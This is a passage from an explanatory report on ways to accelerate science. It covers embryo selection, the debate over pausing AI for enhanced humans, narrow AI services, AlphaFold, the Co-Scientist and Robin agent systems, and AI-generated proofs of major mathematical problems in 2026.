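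This fits *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), in which Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, though large effects could build up over several generations.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

The same paper describes a technique that could make selection much more powerful. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryo of a first batch and turn them into eggs or sperm. They would combine these with eggs or sperm made from another selected embryo, choose the best of the resulting embryos and repeat the process. Each round would produce a new generation but might take months, because the embryos wouldn't have to grow into adults first. The parents would have a child only from the last batch.

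The gains add up because each round mixes the genes again, which creates new differences to choose from. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would gain 58 points with a perfect predictor and about 17 with an accuracy of 0.3. The true gains would be lower because selection uses up the variation and closely related embryos differ less. The predictor may also become less accurate with each round as the embryos become less like the people whose data was used to build it.

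Biologists have raised mice from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, but the method isn't ready for human reproduction. Even if it worked, mutations would be a serious worry, because cells pick them up when they grow in a dish and every further round gives them more time to do so.

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it wouldn't depend on which variants the parents have. However, editing requires more knowledge than selection. Selection can use a variant that is merely correlated with higher scores, even if the real cause is another variant nearby, because an embryo usually inherits both. Changing only the first variant would achieve nothing. And because each variant has a tiny effect, a large gain would take many edits, each of which could damage the DNA elsewhere.

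The best-known attempt in humans had a more limited aim. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after editing a single gene in their embryos to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned the work, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Many countries forbid pregnancies with edited embryos. Selecting embryos doesn't require changing their DNA, and some companies already offer IVF patients predictions of their embryos' intelligence. For the next few decades, selection among a handful of embryos is therefore more realistic than either of the stronger methods.

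### From higher scores to more discoveries

Within today's range of ability, higher test scores probably lead to more or better discoveries. Among Olympiad contestants, the benefit of a higher score shows no sign of disappearing at the top. But repeated selection could in theory go far beyond that range. Simply adding the gains from ten rounds with a perfect predictor gives an IQ of about 215. No one can say what that score would mean, because IQ describes a person's position among other people and there is nobody comparable.

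The biology might also stop working as predicted. The formula for the expected gain assumes that the effects of helpful variants keep adding up, however many a person has. Animal breeders have changed some traits far beyond their original range, so the assumption isn't absurd, but they have also bred animals with weak hearts and bad joints. A person with thousands of variants chosen for test scores could have problems that don't occur in people with an ordinary mix of variants.

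Enhanced children might also lack the motivation or training to do research. Even among the Olympiad contestants, nearly four out of five didn't take a doctorate in mathematics, though some went into other sciences. Enhanced children would be free to become lawyers or musicians, and parents who paid for selection might prefer a better-paid career for them. A state that wanted researchers would have to make research attractive or pressure the children, and pressuring them would be wrong and would probably produce unhappy scientists.

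Enhanced researchers would probably learn faster, which could become more valuable as the amount to learn grows. They could also help each other. If an enhanced researcher working alone would be held back mainly by a lack of colleagues who could follow the work, a hundred working together might do more than a hundred times as much. Nobody has tested this, and present data on exceptional people may not show the effect because they mostly work among less exceptional colleagues.

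The hardest limit is time. A child from an embryo selected in 2026 would be ready to start research in about 2052. Agarwal and Gaule's contestants were under 20, and 90% of those who earned a doctorate in mathematics did so within 13 years of their last contest, so some would start later. More able children might finish school early, but they would still need years to grow up.

After that, the change would be gradual. If researchers work for about 40 years, even in the impossible case that every child born from 2027 on were enhanced, enhanced people would not make up half of all researchers until the 2070s. By then, research effort growing at 4% a year would have increased nearly sixfold without any enhancement. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of scientists' work declines steadily over their careers. If the same holds for enhanced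 scientists, each group would do its best work soon after starting research, and longer careers would add less than one might hope.

Drugs or gene therapies that worked in adults would avoid most of this delay, but none has yet produced a large gain in intelligence. If very many people used it, enhancement could thus make research perhaps twice as fast in the second half of this century, or faster still if repeated selection worked. Enhancement is unlikely to matter much if general AI researchers arrive before the 2050s.

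### Halting AI and waiting for enhanced humans

Some people would prefer to enhance humans before building superintelligent AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. They want governments to impose a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities it needs, and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help humanity make the transition to superintelligence safely, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

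The plan needs a small team of enhanced humans to solve only one problem: how to build a superintelligence that does what people want. The team's size matters little for this, but its ability might matter a great deal if ordinary researchers would keep making the same subtle mistakes. The team would have to be much more capable than the best scientists alive today. Choosing one embryo in ten wouldn't be enough, so the plan depends on repeated selection or gene editing. It also depends on a ban that governments can enforce for decades, and on the team wanting what everyone else wants.

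Bostrom replies that waiting also does harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a dangerous operation. The patient could also die without the operation, so its risk isn't a sufficient reason to refuse.

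In his simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it, their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now gives a longer expected life than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

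This holds for any x below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Yudkowsky and Soares, though, seem to want a long delay, not a permanent end to AI. Bostrom also models delays. He assumes that the risk of disaster falls as safety research advances, while people keep dying at today's rate. The best delay in his model is usually less than ten years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow, and if people care less about distant years of life.

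One can use his assumptions to test the plan for enhanced humans. Suppose scientists need ten years to develop the technique and the children need 25 to grow up. At today's rate, about 2.2 billion people would die during those 35 years. With a constant yearly risk of death of one in 40, someone alive now would have a 42% chance of surviving that long. Even if the team then made superintelligence perfectly safe, the expected remaining life would be about 607 years:

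23 years during the wait + 0.42 × 1,400 years afterwards ≈ 607 years

An immediate launch would give 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which is less than 607 if x is above about 57%. By this calculation, someone should accept the plan if they think the risk is 95% but reject it if they think the risk is 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk near certainty, so Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day doesn't refute them. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

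Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and a long delay is easier to justify, as he argued in 2003. But ordinary researchers would keep working on safety during the 35 years. If they could make superintelligence safe in ten, people would die needlessly while waiting for the enhanced team. The plan makes sense only if the problem is too hard for people of today's ability but not for people somewhat more able.

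## What groups of narrow AI systems do for research

Unlike enhanced researchers, narrow AI systems already exist, and many laboratories use them every day. Each system does only one kind of task, but a research project involves many. If enough of these systems worked together, they might be able to do the work of a general AI researcher.

### Drexler's collection of services

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks they could. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticised picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. He suggested looking instead at how people develop AI systems and what tasks the systems do, and he called this model "comprehensive AI services".

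Sotala (2020), writing on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes a service as an AI system that delivers limited results for some task, using limited resources and time. To make one, researchers choose a problem, define the range of possible solutions, state an objective and use an optimisation method to find a system that meets it. A service can still be far better than any human at its task. A superhuman translation program would need to know a lot about engineering and history, but would stop once it finished the translation.

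In a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI systems can take over the tasks that make up research and development, including the development of new AI systems. For example, a programmer today might spend weeks making a program for a biologist that recognises a rare kind of cell in microscope images. In Drexler's scheme, existing AI services would develop the program on request and add it to the collection of services. No single system would have to be general, because the collection could grow to cover any new task.

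One objection is that someone must still choose the questions and combine the answers. In the drug example at the start of this report, people passed results between three programs. If all the proposed molecules fail in the laboratory, the predicted structure may be wrong, the protein may change shape when a molecule binds to it, or the protein may have nothing to do with the disease. None of the three programs is designed to find out which explanation is right, so someone who understands the whole project has to do it.

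A defender of Drexler could reply that diagnosing failures and planning projects are tasks too, so services could do them and leave the final decisions to people. But a service that could work out why a project in any field had failed would be very close to a general AI researcher. The main difference would be that it stopped after giving its answer. That could matter a great deal for safety but matters much less for the speed of research. Drexler's proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to organise very capable AI than as a way to do without general ability.

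### What AlphaFold does

AlphaFold is the best-known narrow system in science. Its input is a protein's sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that link into a chain to form the protein. The program searches databases for similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines such clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment. It then predicts the positions of the protein's atoms and rates its confidence in each part of the chain from 0 to 100.

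In 2020 AlphaFold won a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Jumper and colleagues (2021), who developed the program, reported a typical error of about one ångström in the position of the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large.

A biologist who only needs a protein's approximate shape can now look up AlphaFold's prediction instead of spending months trying to grow crystals. Experimenters also use the predictions as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data, which has made some experiments faster.

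AlphaFold has also left many problems unsolved. Its developers released predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, but only 58% of the amino acids had confident predictions. Some of the rest belong to parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. The original version also predicted a single shape for each protein, although many proteins work by changing shape. A later version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins bind to DNA and small molecules, but chemists still have to check whether a molecule really binds. No version can identify which protein causes a disease or predict whether blocking it would help patients.

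AlphaFold's success also depended on conditions that are rare in science. Over about fifty years, experimenters had built a public database of 170,000 protein structures, and the contest gave a clear measure of success. No comparable set of solved examples exists for finding the cause of a disease. Narrow systems should therefore spread fastest in fields that already have plenty of data and an agreed way to score an answer. Elsewhere, someone has to collect the data before a narrow system can help.

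### Why 80 years of experiments isn't 80 years of biology

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years to match one year of AlphaFold's output. This apparently enormous speed-up depends on their figure of 300 billion hours of research, which is 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, for each of 200 million structures. Finishing in 80 years would take nearly two million people, about one in six of the world's researchers, working on nothing else.

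Experimenters were never going to determine 200 million protein structures. They add about 15,000 a year to the public database, so that many would take them more than 13,000 years. One could just as fairly claim, then, that AlphaFold did 13,000 years of work in one year. Such figures depend on how many people are assumed to be doing the work, and they are a very poor measure of how far biology has advanced.

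The structures also differ greatly in value. Many are of closely related proteins, so each one after the first few adds little. Experimenters had mostly chosen proteins that someone had a reason to study, while AlphaFold's database includes huge numbers that nobody may ever look at.

A better estimate would start from how much of biologists' work AlphaFold replaced. If determining structures took up 5% of their time, doing it instantly would leave them about 5% more time for everything else. The gain could be larger, because fast access to structures makes new kinds of research possible. Biologists can now search millions of proteins for similar shapes, which they couldn't do when each structure took months. But even if AlphaFold doubled the value of everything biologists do, which nobody claims, that would still fall far short of 80 years of progress in one.

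### Google's Co-Scientist

AlphaFold doesn't choose questions or combine its results with other evidence. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two groups of AI agents that do some of this work. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system, which turns a scientist's research goal into a ranked list of hypotheses and suggested experiments.

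A Supervisor agent divides the work. The Generation agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses, and the Reflection agent criticises them as a peer reviewer would. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and gives each an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. The Evolution agent improves the highest-rated hypotheses, and the Ranking agent compares the new versions too. The Proximity agent groups similar ideas, and the Meta-review agent collects common criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

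Some of these roles clearly help. The Reflection agent rated the novelty of already published ideas at 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computation. But the system's own agents assign these ratings, so the increase could partly reflect hypotheses becoming more persuasive rather than better.

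Human experts also compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary language models on 11 research goals, ranking the four sets of answers from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given an average of 2.5.

The laboratory tests are more informative. Experts picked five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. One of them, binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations in three of the four types of leukaemia cell tested. However, it had shown only limited benefit in an earlier trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease, but nobody has shown that this works.

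In a harder test, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved growth in the most sensitive type of leukaemia cell, while the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison needed 180. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose strong enough to affect them would have harmed the non-leukaemia cells more. KIRA6 might help against some forms of the disease, but it's a long way from being a treatment.

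Co-Scientist also suggested three kinds of drug target for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small lumps of lab-grown liver tissue. In another test, biologists asked it how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not published it. The system's top suggestion, produced in two days, matched their finding that the pieces use the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. This is impressive, but only the biologists' experiments showed that the suggestion was right.

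The claimed speed-up is for the thinking that comes before an experiment. Scientists who took part said Co-Scientist did work that would have taken them days or even weeks. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the instructions and about three hours reviewing the results. If the same work would have taken the expert two weeks without the system, it cut the expert's time by a factor of twenty. But if the laboratory work took another six months, the whole project would finish only about 7% sooner. Gottweis and colleagues didn't time a comparable team without the system, so even the estimated saving on the thinking is based on the scientists' opinions.

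Human experts also chose the diseases and research goals, picked the candidates to test, and ran the experiments, so the hit rates reflect their work as well as Co-Scientist's. There was no comparison group to show whether the experts would have found equally good drugs without Co-Scientist.

### FutureHouse's Robin

Robin, a system from the San Francisco non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also interprets experimental results and uses them to propose new experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, describes three specialised agents. Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes detailed reports, and Finch analyses data. Robin coordinates them and uses a language model to rank hypotheses.

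The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten ways the disease might develop, each with a laboratory test. Its top-ranked idea was to help certain cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. Crow then reviewed about 400 more papers, and Robin suggested 30 existing drugs.

According to the preprint, the researchers tested the top five. A compound called Y-27632 made the cells take up more waste, and Robin suggested measuring which genes had become more active. The activity of a gene that helps cells get rid of fats had risen threefold. Robin also proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, another eye disease.

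It is less clear how well ripasudil works. Finch's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in the uptake of waste, while a human scientist's analysis of the same experiment showed only a 1.75-fold increase. The preprint describes the two methods as similar, apart from a correction that made little difference, so the gap remains unexplained. The researchers also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. Both analyses suggest that ripasudil has a useful effect in cells, but their disagreement about the size of that effect shows why someone should check an AI system's analysis before relying on it.

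The idea's novelty is also debatable. Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 helped eye cells clear waste, and other scientists had suggested the same class of drugs for a different form of macular degeneration. Robin connected these findings with the dry form. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, some people on social media called the idea obvious in retrospect, and Robin's developers told the magazine that it was not a bold creative leap. Still, useful connections can go unnoticed for years, and a system that reads hundreds of papers for each question could find many of them.

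Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that they went from the first idea for the system to submitting the paper in two and a half months. That is fast, especially since it includes developing Robin. But the work tested known drugs on cells, not in animals or patients, and there is no human team to compare it with.

The same announcement calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", which overstates Robin's independence. People chose the disease and decided how many drugs to test. They turned Robin's outlines into usable laboratory procedures, and they replaced the material it suggested for the waste test with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. They also told Finch what kind of analysis to do, and Finch needed carefully written instructions from experts to give reliable results. But Robin did most of the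 reading, proposed the drugs and carried out the main data analysis, which would have been a large part of a junior researcher's job.

### Groups with thousands of agents

Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* (2026) reports that in a more recent and much larger project, Stanford researchers used 37,000 agents to study how to choose targets for new drugs. Agents worked on individual clinical trials, collecting data on each drug's safety and effectiveness. Together they catalogued about 50,000 trials in less than a week, which the researchers said could take human teams years. The task is ideal for a group because an agent working on one trial doesn't have to wait for the others. This fits the earlier experiments, where teams of agents did best on work that divides easily.

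The agents looked at drugs that target genes active mainly in one cell type that also switch on and off sharply. They found that these drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market than drugs with broader targets. If this holds up, it could help companies avoid expensive failures. But the pattern comes from past trials, and companies that chose such targets may also have differed in other ways.

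The Stanford system then proposed a drug for lung cancer that would carry a toxin to cells with a protein called B7-H3. It used only information from before January 2025, and the researchers count a company's later success with the same approach as independent support. But companies were already testing such drugs in patients before 2025, which weakens this evidence because the agents could have found the idea in the literature. The researchers plan to test some of the system's other proposals in the laboratory.

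In all these cases, the slow part begins after the agents finish. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that evidence for a full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment and back to a better hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. Each check in biology is slow and expensive and often gives only part of the answer, whereas a program can check a mathematical solution at almost no cost. Automated laboratories (covered in a later section) could make some of these biological checks cheaper.

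### Are these groups really narrow?

Co-Scientist and Robin aren't clearly narrow AI. Every agent in the tested version of Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, a general language model that can write poems or computer code. Robin used one general model to form hypotheses and another to rank them. The agents differ mainly in their instructions and tools. AlphaFold can do only its own task, but Google could turn a Reflection agent into a Generation agent by changing its instructions.

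Each group, taken as a whole, does a narrow job. Robin takes the name of a disease and returns a ranked list of drugs to test. Its developers first let it decide which tools to use and when, but it almost always used them in the same order, so they replaced its choices with a fixed procedure. Co-Scientist accepts a wider range of goals, but it still stops once it has delivered its hypotheses. Both therefore resemble Drexler's services. But both also need a general model to combine the specialised work, which sceptics of his proposal can cite. Co-Scientist can even use AlphaFold as a tool.

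These results therefore can't show that a collection of truly narrow systems could do without a general one. They also don't show the limits of the approach, since both systems used models that are now well behind the best available. Gottweis and colleagues expect better models to improve Co-Scientist without any redesign. But better models might also make its elaborate division of labour less useful. In the same paper, they report that newer reasoning models performed competitively in their tests while using much less computation than Co-Scientist.

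The range of tasks has also been small. According to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026), both groups presented only biological results, and most of their hypotheses were that a certain drug would work for a certain disease. Such problems suit today's agents because the number of drugs is limited, the literature is large and tests on cells are fairly quick. Neither paper tested the much harder task of deciding which unexplained observation deserves ten years of work.

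### Do scientists achieve more with AI?

A few successful projects can't show how AI affects science as a whole. The largest study of that question is a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Most of that period predates modern language models, so the results mainly concern narrower tools, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in data.

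According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics was 4.63% smaller with AI, and scientists engaged 22% less with each other's work. The researchers used a language model to identify papers that had used AI. They checked its judgements against those of experts, and it scored 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every such paper and flagged no others.

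The threefold difference in papers is probably much larger than the effect of AI. Suppose scientists in large laboratories publish six papers a year, those in small ones publish two, and only the large laboratories can afford AI specialists. AI users would then publish three times as many papers even if AI made no difference. Ambitious scientists may also be quicker to try new tools, and papers that use AI may attract citations because AI is fashionable. Following the same scientists before and after they started using AI would remove some of these differences, though a scientist might take up AI just when a new grant or promotion was about to raise their output anyway.

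It is also uncertain whether AI causes the narrowing. AI tools need data, so scientists who use them tend to work on topics with plenty of it. Some would have chosen those topics anyway. Others may have left less popular subjects because AI couldn't help with them, and only those moves would mean that AI had narrowed science. The comparison shows only an association, and the researchers' own project page, *The Thrill of Surprise*, says AI use is "associated with" a smaller range.

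The explanation is still plausible, because AlphaFold shows how strongly a tool can favour questions with good data. If both results were causal, AI would be helping each user publish far more papers while slightly narrowing the range of topics science covers. That could be good for science if the extra papers were useful, or bad if the lost topics included the beginnings of new fields, which usually have little data. We can't tell which from counts of papers and topics.

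The best way to measure the effect is to give an AI tool to randomly chosen scientists and compare them with the rest. In a 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that a large company had introduced an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in random order, and that those who had it discovered 44% more materials. Newspapers and economists cited the result widely. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. AI may well help materials scientists, but neither the 44% figure nor later estimates that rely on it are evidence that it does.

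## How general AI researchers compare with human ones so far

No AI system clearly counts as a general AI researcher yet, but the largest AI companies have general models that now do parts of a researcher's work with little help. The models' results are most impressive when answers are easy to check. Checking is easy in mathematics, hard in biology, and somewhere in between in AI research.

### Why mathematics came first

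Answers that are easy to check help AI companies train their models. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers give a model tasks with objectively correct answers and reward it for getting them right. Unsolved mathematical problems provide very hard tasks of this kind. Developers have no equally reliable way to reward a model for choosing a good research question.

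The checking usually uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs as code. A small part of Lean called the kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. The kernel can have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

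Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is the one its author meant to prove. Suppose someone claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the statement they enter covers only even numbers below a million. Lean would accept a valid proof of that statement, and the conjecture would still be open. So a person has to read the statement, which is usually short even if the proof has millions of lines.

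### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI system had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

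International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* gives OpenAI's figures for the work. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean.

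This would have cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The world spends about $240,000 a year on research per researcher, so the same money would pay for 25 to 42 human researchers for a year. Nobody knows whether an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of a person's, but if it does, the agents did about 440 years of full-time work in less than four days.

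Human mathematicians were already close to the answer, so OpenAI didn't bring it forward by 90 years. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were making progress with AI tools. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the problems. If mathematicians would otherwise have found a solution by 2028, OpenAI brought it forward by about two years.

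Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it admits, and thinks the agents themselves may have had this information. OpenAI denies using his and Alpöge's prompts or proofs. If Buckmaster is right, the agents contributed less than it seems.

OpenAI solved only a "forced" version of the Navier-Stokes problem, in which an outside force keeps pushing the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

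Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct, mainly because Lean had accepted it. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not the argument in the paper.

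### Hundreds of results in a day

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on one day in October. The Economist describes the release as solutions to more than 300 open questions. Many of the manuscripts came with machine-checked Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The total also doesn't show how many of the results are important.

We also can't tell from it how often the model fails. Solving 300 problems out of 400 would be very different from solving 300 out of 30,000. In September OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and used more than half of the 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. AGMAI, an independent panel of mathematicians, has asked AI companies to disclose how they select problems, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. Without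 that information, outsiders can't work out a success rate.

### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known assumption in computer science about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem can be described with a row of switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition.

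With n switches there are 2^n settings, so trying them all for 100 switches would take about 10^30 attempts. There are much better methods, but the number of steps they need in the worst case still grows exponentially. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, implies that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, where c is some fixed number above zero. Both companies claim a method that needs only

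2^O(n × log log n / √log n) steps

The O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the fraction is still 0.97 for a million switches and 0.66 for 10^30. The method would therefore overturn a belief about the limits of computing without giving anyone a faster program soon. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost everyone.

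A month later, people had not confirmed either proof, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Lean had accepted both, but OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower method than the one in its paper. That method is still fast enough to disprove the hypothesis. At Anthropic, AI models wrote the Lean proof, and other copies of the same models, which may share their blind spots, compared it with the paper.

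Volunteers have since closed some of the gaps. One, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements but didn't compare them with the papers. Another, Carlos Toledo, noticed that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers described something closer to an ordinary computer. He later reported checks, written largely by Claude, that connect the two. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising a human review but haven't set a date for a verdict.

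Their caution has a precedent. Another mathematician found a serious error in László Babai's famous algorithm for comparing networks 14 months after he published it. Babai's proof had no Lean check, though, so a similar hidden error is less likely here.

A shorter argument may settle the question sooner. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have posted an 18-page proof that the hypothesis is false. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas are their own and that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and develop them. If their proof is right, people working with AI needed only about a month to find an argument that other experts can read.

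Anthropic says its model found the method with 14 million tokens and no human input. At the price NPR used for Navier–Stokes, that many tokens would cost roughly $650 to $1,100, about as much as one day of an average researcher's work. Anthropic's token count may leave out failed attempts, but even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be a tiny fraction of what people have spent studying the hypothesis.

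These costs will probably fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, the Navier–Stokes run would cost about $2,000 in six years. A university department could then try a thousand such problems for $2 million, though it might solve few of them.

### Verified proofs that people can't read

The best-checked and most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge says the same method proves a broader version of the hypothesis, on which many other theorems in number theory depend.

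The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. Nobody did all this for the exponential time hypothesis, so the Riemann result is much more secure.

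A few people still dispute the proof. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that a self-described physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw spread widely online, but that experts think the proof has held up. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers paying a prize.

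This was a joint effort, unlike Anthropic's work on the exponential time hypothesis. Alpöge, a specialist in number theory, says he guided Claude to the right approach and that it "far outpaced" him near the end. This is his own account, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. He hasn't published a readable version, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

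*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that Alpöge's timeline for the work covers less than six weeks. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. If they would otherwise have been right, the proof came about nine years early. That estimate is shaky because many forecasters rarely update their predictions. They may also have expected AI to find the proof, in which case human mathematicians working alone would have taken even longer.

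OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem, shows a different way AI can help. The problem is to prove that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound and predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted its proof of soundness on 10 November. They checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but they don't claim to understand the full 1,147-page argument, which OpenAI hasn't released.

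The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, the problem stayed unsolved because too few very able people were willing to work through a long and complicated argument. Copies of an AI system can relieve such a shortage. Witten knows of no comparable earlier work on the second part, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

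Mathematicians value a proof less if nobody understands it, because they usually want an explanation they can use on other problems. James Maynard, another winner of the Fields Medal, told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Impagliazzo says that the thinking behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution. By that standard, mathematics has advanced less in 2026 than one would think from the list of solved problems.

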